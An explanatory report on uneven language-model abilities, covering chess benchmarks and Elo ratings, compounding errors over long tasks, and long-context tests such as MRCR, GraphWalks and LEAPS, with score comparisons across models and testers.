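# Where large language models fall short on long inputs and chess, and what this shows about their generality

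## What benchmark scores measure, and the terms needed to read them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies train these models further to answer questions, write software and solve problems, and publish their scores on standard tests to show how well they do. The results are uneven. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Yet in the best-known studies of chess, models that were strong in other fields made illegal moves and received novice ratings. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the highest-rated model, OpenAI's o3 at its low effort setting, was rated about 758 on the scale used by the website chess.com. In *ChessArena* (Liu,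 He and colleagues, 2025), several models chose illegal moves even when the prompt listed all the legal ones.

Those chess studies used models from 2025 or before, which explains part of the contrast. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimate a rating of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the scale of the chess site Lichess. These ratings are typical of strong amateurs, while the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Sol scored 83.0% on the same FrontierMath set, so there is still a gap between these models' chess and their mathematics, but it is much narrower than the older studies suggest.

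Language models' abilities are uneven beyond chess too, a pattern that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls "jagged intelligence." The report contrasts a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a test of reading analog clocks, on which the top model was right 50.1% of the time and humans 90.1%. The two results may come from different models, which is a common weakness of such comparisons.

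### Benchmarks and what they stand for

A benchmark is a task and a scoring rule that together stand in for an ability nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives GSM8K as an example. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school math word problems, and the rule gives credit only when an answer exactly matches the correct one. A model's score is the share of the available credit it earns.

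A claim about "reasoning" based on that share requires an inference. Psychologists face the same difficulty with personality tests, and they call the degree to which a score is evidence about the trait or ability in question construct validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. Of the articles presenting these benchmarks, 78.2% defined the ability being tested, but only 53.4% offered evidence that the test measured it, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

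A full game of chess tests both a model's playing strength and its ability to send moves in the required form. In games that Kolasani and colleagues ran against an opponent that moved at random, models without special training in step-by-step reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of games by breaking the instructions and 2.8% by checkmate. Their scores are therefore a misleading measure of chess skill.

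*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes a remedy from the social sciences, which is to use several tests of the same ability and check that their scores agree with one another more than with scores for other abilities.

Test questions can also be faulty. Stanford HAI cites rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% across nine widely used benchmarks, with GSM8K the worst. The rates for whole tests could be much lower, because the accompanying chart labels the quantity as precision at 50, which normally means the share of real faults among the fifty most suspicious questions. But even a few bad questions put the highest attainable score below 100%. If the questions have leaked into a model's training text, its score will be too high.

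### Two senses of generality

People who call a model "general" may mean either of two things. The first is that it does well on many tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define this formally in *On the Measure of a Model*. Let f(t) be the model's score on task t, scaled from 0 to 1, and let Q be a probability distribution over tasks, which sets how much each task counts. The model's generality is the expected value of f(t) when t is drawn from Q.

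But somebody has to choose Q. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments between ten leading models of February 2026 on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess but lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2 won the most at poker and came fourth at chess. Which of the two plays games better depends on how much weight each game gets. Dhar and colleagues themselves regard a bare mean as insufficient, because two models can have the same mean even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

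Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Its top level is a "fully general" system, which can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. A model could not reach that level through success at mathematics alone, however great.

The second sense concerns tasks that nobody prepared the model for. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces it to the early AI researcher John McCarthy and argues that it is the sense that matters. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, engineers can bring a system to almost any level at almost any single task, so its skill at that task reveals little about how it would cope with another. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other things, but even a very strong chess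 program may lack such abilities.

A model trained on a thousand kinds of task has breadth, the first sense, but may still fail at the next kind. The second sense is harder to test, because outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training and because being "not prepared" for a task is a matter of degree. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small chess models only on games in which no check ever occurs, then gave them the first check of an unseen game. These models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with full training.

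A related experiment left the replies to check in the text but removed the training signal for predicting them. The resulting model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. So the models had learned much from the rest of chess about which replies are good, but far less about which are legal. This is evidence about transfer within one game, and it would be a stretch to conclude anything from it about a game the model was not trained on.

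### Tokens, context windows, reasoning models and harnesses

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model receives it, though not always where a person would. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their model's tokenizer split the names of chess squares inconsistently, so they added a separate token for each of the 64 squares and each of the 12 piece types.

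The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. The user's text, the earlier conversation and the model's own output all count toward this limit. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 had a window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. When a long session outgrows the window, the usual solution is compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier attempt to fix a program failed.

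A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Most offer effort settings that limit the chain's length, and a result should name the setting used. For example, "o3 (low)" and "o3 (medium)" are the same model with different limits. This matters for the comparison at the start of this section because the rating of 758 is for o3 on low effort, whereas OpenAI's launch page gives each model's best score at any effort.

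The harness is the software around a model in a test, including the prompt, any tools the model can call, the handling of memory and the rules for retries. In Game Arena's chess harness, the model receives the moves so far and the current position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which records a full chess position in one line of text. It doesn't receive a list of legal moves, and it must answer with one move in standard notation. After an illegal move, the harness tells the model only that the move is invalid. The model loses the game if it fails a fourth time in the same turn.

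Kolasani and colleagues built their chess benchmark differently. Their models saw no game history, and had to call one tool to see the board, another to get the legal moves and a third to make a move. The researchers then tested variants of this setup over thirty games each against the random-moving opponent, counting a draw as half a win. When they put the board and the legal moves straight into the prompt and left only the move-making tool, the score of o4-mini (low) rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, and that of Grok 3 Mini (low) from 61.7% to 71.7%. With only thirty games, chance could explain Grok 3 Mini's gain, but it is unlikely to explain the 23 points that o4-mini gained from the simpler interface.

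### Elo ratings

Chess players, and increasingly AI researchers, express strength as an Elo rating, a number computed from results against other rated players. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, then A's expected score against B is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, and an advantage of 400 points gives about 0.91. A player rated 758 who meets one rated 1500 is 742 points behind, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^1.855), or about 1.4%. That is roughly one win and one draw in a hundred games.

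The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating in a pool changes no predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a rating is meaningful only relative to the opponents used to calculate it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set their lowest-rated model to 0, which puts Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325. Kolasani and colleagues instead played their models against a chess engine (a program built to play chess) at several strengths, took the engine's published ratings as fixed, and looked for the rating at which a model's expected total score equals its actual total. Any error in the engine's ratings therefore affects their figure of 758.

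The difference between 758 and 1325, or between 758 and the 2071 that Bhaskar and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Sol, does not measure progress. The number in an engine's name can also differ from its rating. Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs and that no model beat in the tests by Liu and colleagues, is rated about 1600 on Lichess.

### Small error rates over many steps

Most benchmarks consist of separate questions, so a wrong answer loses credit only for that question. In a game of chess or a long calculation, one bad step can ruin the whole. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t. A model that is 99% reliable per step completes 40 steps without error in 67% of attempts, while one that is 99.9% reliable does so in 96%. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one point.

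In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to some level s. The number is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long, so progress that looks negligible on short questions can be large on long ones.

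The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that the model never recovers from one. Real tests break these assumptions in ways that can make failure less likely or more likely. Retries make it less likely. If a model made illegal moves 1% of the time and each retry were independent, it would fail four times in a row once in a hundred million turns. But a model that has misread the board may well repeat its mistake, which would make four failures in a row more common.

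In the other direction, earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for the chance to fall that low. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the conversation and found that models made more new errors when the history contained more of them. Reasoning models mostly did not show this effect, and GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The simple formula therefore gives a reasonable first estimate for a long task, but it predicts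 the performance of any particular model poorly.

An average over benchmarks, by contrast, dilutes a weak spot. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an index that combines 39 benchmarks. In a plain average of 39 scores, 38 could rise by ten points each while the last stayed the same, and the average would rise by 9.7 points. Models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, but the average alone cannot show whether any one domain has improved with the rest.

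## Finding one exact passage among near-copies in a million tokens

A context window of a million tokens can hold about eight novels of ordinary length, but a model may not be able to use all that text. The simplest way to test this is to ask the model to reproduce one passage.

In the single-needle test, also called the needle in a haystack, a tester inserts a short statement (the needle) into a long text about something else (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. The tester repeats this with texts of different lengths and the needle at different depths. By 2026 the test was saturated, meaning that the best scores were too close to the maximum to separate models. According to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of Brazilian language models, most current models score above 98%, so the Sabiá-4 developers turned to a harder test.

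A score of 98% is weak evidence that a model can use a long text, because the needle differs so much from its surroundings. Suppose the haystack is a collection of history essays and the needle is "The code for the storeroom is 7142." If the question is "What is the code for the storeroom?", the model only has to find where "code" and "storeroom" occur together. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, calls this lexical retrieval and argues that high scores on it have led people to think long inputs are largely a solved problem. It points to NoLiMa, a variant in which the question and the needle don't share their key words. For example, the needle might be "Anna lives beside the Eiffel Tower" and the question "Who lives in Paris?" Models do significantly worse on such pairs.

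The single-needle test also leaves out cases where several passages fit the question equally well, which are common in real documents. A contract may exist in five drafts, or a user may have asked for four rewrites of the same email.

### How MRCR works

Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can find one passage among near-copies of it. Kiran Vodrahalli and colleagues proposed the test in 2024, and OpenAI later published a version that other developers now use too. Each problem is a long synthetic conversation in which a user repeatedly requests short pieces of writing and an assistant supplies them. In the hardest version, called "8-needle", eight of the requests are identical, so their answers share a form and a subject but differ in wording. At the end, the user asks for one of the eight answers by its position, say the third, and the model must reproduce only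 that one, word for word.

In a miniature example, a conversation contains many requests, eight of which read "Write a one-line poem about rain." The assistant's third rain poem is "Rain taps the roof." and its fifth is "Grey drops fall." At the end, the user asks for the third rain poem again, with a given string of random characters before it.

OpenAI's scoring code first checks for the random string and gives 0 if it is missing. Otherwise the code removes the string and compares the reply with the original, using a standard function of the Python programming language. The function finds the longest stretch of characters that the two texts share, then searches again on either side of it. If M is the number of characters in all the shared stretches and T is the number of characters in the two texts together, then

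match ratio = 2M / T

An exact copy of the third poem scores 1. The reply "Rain taps the roofs." shares 19 characters with the original, out of 39 in the two texts together, so it scores 2 × 19/39, or 0.97. The fifth poem shares 6 characters out of 35 and scores 2 × 6/35, or 0.34. The right poem without the random string scores 0. A model that gave these four replies to four such problems would have a mean match ratio of 58%, although it picked the right poem three times out of four. The answers in the real test are much longer, so a single slip lowers the score less, and a wrong poem usually scores lower.

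Counting makes the task harder than it looks. To identify the third poem, a model has to notice all of the first three, because if it overlooks one it will return the fourth. As with the steps of a long task, a model that notices each relevant passage with probability p, independently of the others, finds the k-th passage with probability p^k, provided that it never counts an irrelevant one. If the requested position is equally likely to be any of the n positions, the chance of success is

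(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

If p is 95%, this gives scores of 93% for two needles, 88% for four and 80% for eight. The score falls as the number of near-copies grows, even though the model's ability to notice passages stays the same.

Zero is also the wrong baseline for these scores, because a model that picked one of the eight passages at random and copied it perfectly would score at least 12.5%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score below this baseline, 10.8%, on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The same model scored 18.5% on inputs about four times as long. Poor recall alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, so Sonnet 4.5 probably failed many problems in some other way, such as leaving out the random string.

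### Why two MRCR scores may not be comparable

People often compare MRCR scores from different versions of the test, and the easiest difference to miss is the number of needles. GPT-5 scored 95.2% with two needles at 128,000 tokens, according to *OpenAI-MRCR*, a page on the benchmark-collecting website LLM Stats. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that GPT-5.2, a later model, scored 85.6% with eight needles at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The lower score doesn't show that the newer model was worse. By the formula above, a model that scores 95.2% with two needles detects each passage about 97% of the time, and at that rate it would score about 86% with eight.

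The name "MRCR v2" has also covered different sets of problems. OpenAI corrected its data on 5 December 2025, and Anthropic used the corrected set under that name for Opus 4.6. Yet *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores, lists a June 2025 result for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same name. The survey also notes that Google has advertised an MRCR score of 91.5% at 128,000 tokens, although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 58.0% with eight needles on inputs up to that length. It tentatively attributes the higher score to the use of four needles or the first version of the test.

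OpenAI sorts its problems by length into eight bands, each twice as long as the one before, from 4K–8K tokens up to 512K–1M (K means 1,024). When Anthropic writes "256K", it means the band that ends there, 128K–256K. This is easy to confuse with the next band, 256K–512K, for which OpenAI and Meta also publish scores. Opus 4.6's 91.9% at "256K" should therefore be compared with GPT-5.4's 79.3% at 128K–256K. Comparing it with GPT-5.4's 57.5% at 256K–512K would make the difference look far too large. Some rankings give no length. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* ranks Opus 4.6 first with 0.930, its score at 128K–256K. With the same settings, it scored 76.0% at 512K–1M.

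Averages over all lengths hide even more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in each of the eight bands. The plain average is 79.5% for GPT-5.4 and 88.0% for GPT-5.5, a difference of 8.5 points. In the longest band, the scores are 36.6% and 74.0%, a difference of 37.4 points.

Even within one table, small score differences between length bands may not be due to length. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all scored 3.5 to 6 points lower at 8K–16K than at 16K–32K. All three models are unlikely to have dipped there by chance, so the problems in the shorter band are probably a little harder.

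Scores also depend on how the test is run. For GPT-5.2 at 128K–256K, Anthropic prints a score of 63.9% from Context Arena, a website whose operators independently test models from different companies, and one of 70.0% from OpenAI's launch announcement. Three months after that launch, OpenAI reported 77.0% for the same model in the same band. *Long Context Benchmarks* suggests different reasoning efforts as one cause. But Anthropic and OpenAI both describe GPT-5.2 as running at its extra-high reasoning setting, so the cause may be something else, perhaps how each tester averaged the results. This 13-point difference for a single model is a reason not to rank two models that are five points apart when their scores come from different testers.

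### Scores near one million tokens

The table below gives 8-needle scores, in percent, for the three longest bands. The dates are when the scores appeared, which for some models was months after release.

| Model | Score published | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2026 | 10.8 | – | 18.5 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 45.4 | – | 24.5 | Context Arena, cited by Anthropic |
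| Gemini 3 Flash | February 2026 | 58.5 | – | 32.6 | Context Arena, cited by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (64K tokens of reasoning) | February 2026 | 91.9 | – | 78.3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | February 2026 | 93.0 | – | 76.0 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 | Anthropic, reprinted by OpenAI |
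| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | – | 91.5 | 73.8 | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | September 2026 | – | 66.3 | 55.5 | Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | – | 98.5 | 98.1 | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 100.0 | 96.3 | OpenAI |

In early 2026, a million-token window did not guarantee that a model could find a passage in it. Gemini 3 Pro, which had a window of that size, scored 24.5% in the longest band, about twice what choosing at random among the eight passages would score. *Long Context Benchmarks* points out that a smaller window could make a model look better. GPT-5.2's window ended at 256K tokens, so its published scores stopped there and did not show the steep decline that appeared when OpenAI extended the window for GPT-5.4.

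OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, the date of its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 mainly on the longest inputs. In the five bands below 128K, no score changed by more than three points, and three of the five fell. Above that length, scores rose by 8 points at 128K–256K, 24 at 256K–512K and 37 at 512K–1M. A general improvement in reasoning would probably have raised the scores in the shorter bands too, since several of them were well short of 100%. It is more likely that OpenAI changed something specific to long inputs in the model's training or design.

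GPT-5.6 Sol gained another ten points at 256K–512K but none in the longest band. Then two models came close to the maximum in the same month. Meta's product page *Muse Spark 1.3* lists 98.1% for that model at 512K–1M, and OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. By the formula for counting, Astra's score would mean it overlooks fewer than one relevant passage in a hundred. MRCR with eight needles is now nearly saturated even at a million tokens, about a year after Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%.

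These scores come from the companies that built the models, except those for the two Gemini models, which Context Arena tested. Scores can differ between testers. For GPT-5.2, Context Arena's score was 6 points below the lower of the two that OpenAI published. Meta's page gives GPT-5.6 Sol the same two scores as OpenAI does, to the decimal, so Meta probably copied them rather than running its own test. For Astra and Sol, OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting, which favors them slightly over models tested at one setting.

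OpenAI left the MRCR cells blank for the Claude and Gemini models in its September table, and Meta did the same for Claude Opus 5. The table above therefore cannot show which company was ahead that month.

OpenAI measured the lengths of its problems with its own tokenizer, and other tokenizers may split the same text into more tokens. Anthropic found that some problems in the longest band, near a million tokens, exceeded the million-token limit that applies to its customers. It ran Claude on the full set using an internal system without that limit, averaging over five attempts, and also scored just the problems that fit within the limit. The two scores were within one percentage point of each other, so running without the limit can't explain Opus 4.6's lead at the time.

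A near-perfect score may also come from training on similar problems. OpenAI's problems are public and the conversations are synthetic, so a developer can generate as many similar ones as it likes. Training on them could teach a model to count near-copies in a conversation without improving its recall in, say, a long legal file. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this happened with Muse Spark 1.3 or Astra.

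### The fall from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Anthropic's best scores on MRCR dropped sharply between February and April 2026. Opus 4.6 had scored 91.9% at 128K–256K tokens and 78.3% at 512K–1M, while Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% and 32.2%. By the formula for counting, overlooked passages in the longest band rose from about one in 18 to one in 4. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (a developer's summary) and the technology website AllThings.How report the drop, and OpenAI printed the same two scores for Opus 4.7 in its own comparison.

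A change in settings is unlikely to be the whole cause. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from runs that allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, but its scores were almost the same, 93.0% and 76.0%, when Anthropic let it adjust its reasoning length at maximum effort.

Opus 4.7 was not weaker overall. Its score rose from 80.8% to 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software faults, and from 53.4% to 64.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. AllThings.How also lists a rise from 54.5% to 98.5% on a visual acuity test. Scores on two web research tests fell, from 83.7% to 79.3% on BrowseComp and from 91.3% to 89.1% on DeepSearchQA, but both declines were far smaller than the one on MRCR.

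Anthropic published the lower scores in the system card and, according to the developer's summary, openly stated that Opus 4.6 was better at this kind of retrieval. The launch announcement instead emphasized that Opus 4.7 was better at keeping notes in files and using them in later sessions, so that new tasks need less text at the start. It also included praise from a customer for the model's consistent performance on long inputs, based on that customer's own tests of research tasks. The praise and the MRCR scores can both be accurate, since a research task seldom depends on telling eight near-copies apart.

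An Anthropic engineer later said publicly that the company was phasing out MRCR and had kept it in the system card for scientific honesty. The engineer said the company was phasing it out because the test piles up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long inputs, and because Anthropic cares more about applied work with long inputs than about finding one exact passage. The company prefers GraphWalks, a test of following links through a large network. It had already left MRCR out of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the engineer said it would do the same for future models.

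There is some evidence for this defense. On the harder of the two GraphWalks tasks, at 256K tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% in Anthropic's own test, and OpenAI lists 76.9% for Opus 4.7. So Opus 4.7 had not lost its general ability to work with long inputs. But the claim that near-copies are artificial is much weaker. Contract drafts, repeated test logs and revised versions of a program are full of them, and a lawyer who asks for the third draft of a clause needs that exact draft. Leaving the test out of future system cards also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the weakness has gone away.

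It is unclear what in training caused the loss. Anthropic may have given the model more practice at coding and note-taking and less at exact recall, or it may have made long inputs cheaper to process by changing how the model handles them. In either case, the company would have accepted worse recall for a gain elsewhere. The loss could also have been an accident that Anthropic found only when testing the finished model. The published scores fit all of these explanations, and only an experiment that changed one part of the training at a time could distinguish them.

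The fall shows that exact recall doesn't automatically improve along with coding, even between two versions of one company's leading model. Meta's score, by contrast, rose sharply. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August 2026, according to *Muse Spark 1.2*, a page by the model-testing company Vals AI. About four weeks later, version 1.3 raised the score at 512K–1M tokens from 55.5% to 98.1%. Meta tested the new version at a higher effort setting, which may account for part of the gain. Still, a rise of 43 points within a month looks more like the result of targeted work than of gradual progress in general ability. Because a newer version may be much better or much worse, anyone who depends on exact recall should check the score of the particular release they use, at the length they need.

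## Tasks that depend on the whole of a long input

A model that can reproduce any passage of a long input may still fail to work out what the passages imply together. In MRCR, the model only has to find the answer in the input and copy it word for word. Many real requests have answers that are not stated anywhere in the input. If someone asks how many of 300 contracts expire this year, no contract contains that number, and a model that overlooks one contract may get the count wrong. Testers have therefore built tasks that require a model to use a long input as well as retrieve something from it.

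### Following links with GraphWalks

OpenAI's GraphWalks gives the model a list of one-way links (edges) between named points (nodes). In one version, the model must name every node that has an edge leading to a given node. In the harder version, it starts at a given node and must name every node it reaches after a set number of steps. Testers make the input longer by adding edges.

Suppose the list is

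A→B, F→G, C→F, B→D, H→C, A→C, B→E, D→H

and the question asks which nodes are two steps from A. The edges from A lead to B and C. From B, the edges lead to D and E, and from C to F, so the answer is D, E and F. Nothing marks C→F as relevant until the model has found A→C, which comes later in the list. The model also has to check the entire list to be sure that A has no third edge.

The F1 score is twice the number of correct nodes in the reply, divided by the number of nodes in the reply plus the number in the true answer. It gives partial credit to incomplete replies, even though they are wrong for anyone who needs the complete set. A model that overlooks B→E replies "D, F" and scores 2 × 2/(2 + 3), or 0.8. If it overlooks A→B instead, it misses the nodes reached through B, replies "F" and scores 0.5.

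Claude Opus 4.7 has a higher published score than Opus 4.6 on the harder version, but a lower one on MRCR. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports scores at five lengths for 25 open-weight models, which are published for anyone to run. The table shows the scores for eight of them, in percent. The recall column averages four tests of finding a stated fact or value.

| Model | Recall, 128K | GraphWalks, 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
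|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.8 | 78.3 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.2 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-Linear | 98.4 | 68.5 | 61.2 | 58.7 | 55.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.1 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94.5 | 42.9 | 53.8 | 45.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 98.3 | 74.7 | 43.9 | 32.4 | 26.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.6 | 75.8 | 61.2 | 44.8 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 98.5 | 33.4 | 23.4 | 21.9 | 14.0 |

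Seven of the eight models score above 92% on recall at 128K, but their GraphWalks scores at that length range from 14% to 78%. Four other Qwen3 models, which scored zero on recall at 128K, all scored exactly 29.0% on GraphWalks, probably because they gave no usable answer and got credit when the correct answer was an empty set. If so, the three lowest scores in the last column are below what a blank reply would earn.

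These figures are averages over both versions of the task, with the search limited to five steps, so they cannot be compared with the published scores for Claude. Yen and colleagues class GraphWalks as a recall test, while *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a reasoning test. The table fits the second view better, since models that are nearly equal on recall can be 60 points apart on GraphWalks.

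### Keeping track of changes and learning from observations

In GraphWalks, most edges are irrelevant to the answer. LEAPS, which Yen and colleagues released in October 2026, comes closer to testing whether a model can use a whole input. The researchers ran 30 models on its twelve datasets, with inputs of 8K to 512K tokens. Six datasets test state tracking, in which the model reads a starting situation and a long series of changes and must report the final situation. The other six test what the researchers call pattern learning, in which the model reads many observations and must predict a new one.

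The simplest state-tracking task is the game of balls under cups. There are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and each line of the input swaps two cups on one table. The model must then say where the three balls on one table are. If a line takes about 15 tokens, an input of 128K tokens holds roughly 8,500 swaps. About 85 of these are on the table in question, and about 34 of those 85 move any given ball. If the model misses one move, it will be wrong about that ball for the rest of the game unless a second mistake happens to correct the first. A model that handles each move correctly 99% of the time would track the ball without a mistake in 71% of games. At 512K tokens, with four times as many moves, that falls to about 25%, compared with 20% for a random guess.

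Another dataset replaces the balls with piles of coins, and most changes add or remove one coin. A model that misses one of these changes is off by one in its count, which barely lowers its score. When the researchers raised the share of swaps between piles from 10% to 90%, scores on short inputs fell by as much as half. The effect of a swap depends on what came before it, while additions can be totaled in any order. By 128K tokens, scores on the two versions had converged at about 60%, below what a model would score by repeating the starting counts.

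Other state-tracking tasks are closer to office work. In one, the model receives some files from a software project, followed by months of edits, and must reproduce a few lines as they stand after the last edit.

In one dataset that tests pattern learning, the model reads a long history of rock-paper-scissors games between two simulated players and must estimate the probability of each player's next move. In another, it sees how an imaginary conference chair ranked earlier papers and must rank new ones by the same hidden preferences. Longer inputs should help on these tasks because they contain more evidence about the pattern.

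The datasets use different scales, so the researchers convert each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean for all models and lengths on that dataset. For the task of finding two software edits that are out of order, for example, the mean is 29% and the standard deviation is 33 points, so a z-score of 1 means about 63% correct. The table gives average z-scores for the five models tested through their developers' paid services. The last row gives the averages for simple strategies, such as guessing at random.

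| Model | State tracking, 8K | 32K | 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
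| Simple strategies | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

On state tracking, the five models' scores differ by at most 0.15 at 8K tokens and by as much as 0.76 at 128K. The models attempted only 50 problems per dataset, so differences of less than about 0.25 could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash is much larger. At 512K tokens, the five models had nearly perfect recall, but they often did no better than the simple strategies on the cups, the coins and a simulated stock exchange.

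The decline in pattern learning is less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.35 between 8K and 128K, but the simple strategies also lost 0.17, which suggests that the problems became harder. In the ranking task, for example, longer inputs contain more papers to rank. Terra improved with length. On state tracking, the simple strategies lost only 0.24, while the five models lost between 0.79 and 1.52, so harder problems can explain only a small part of that decline.

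The researchers told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code, and ran the five commercial models at medium reasoning effort. A short program could follow the cups perfectly, and a model working as a software agent would be free to write one. The scores therefore reflect what a model can do by reading and reasoning more than what it could do with tools. The researchers defend the ban on code by arguing that many real situations are too loosely structured for a program to track.

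### Why some trained models do worse than their base versions

Yen and colleagues found that post-trained open-weight models often did worse on LEAPS than their base models, which have only learned to continue text. This is surprising because post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and often to reason at length before answering, which should help with almost every task.

The gap was largest for reasoning models. At 128K tokens, Qwen3.5-35B had a z-score of −0.93 on state tracking and −1.26 on pattern learning, compared with −0.20 and −0.01 for its base model. Nemotron-3-30B showed a similar loss on state tracking. The difference at that length was small for Gemma-4-31B, and Kimi-Linear did slightly better after post-training.

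These models may have done poorly on long inputs because they ran out of tokens before answering, rather than because post-training damaged their grasp of them. At 128K tokens, Qwen3.5-35B scores far below the simple strategies, which is easier to explain by missing answers than by wrong ones. Reasoning models had about 16,000 extra tokens to think. In one failed attempt at the cups task, a Qwen3.5 model went through the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens before it could answer. At 8K tokens, where there are far fewer swaps to write out, Qwen3.5-35B beat its base model on state tracking, 0.97 to 0.46.

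A larger allowance did not solve the problem, however. Scores often rose when the allowance increased from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but leveled off between 16,000 and 32,000. Some models also inferred a bad rule. Given thousands of market observations, GPT-OSS-120B found two examples where the answer seemed to equal the last number in the data, and applied that rule without checking the rest.

On GraphWalks, the same pair of models gave the opposite result. At 128K tokens, Qwen3.5-35B scored 78.3% and its base model 27.9%. Whether long reasoning helps seems to depend on how much the model has to write down. A search of a few steps needs only a short record, whereas a record of every swap soon becomes too long. The comparison covers only open-weight models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their leading models. All five commercial models in the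 table were post-trained, and at 128K they beat every base model in the study.

### How scores change between 8,000 and one million tokens

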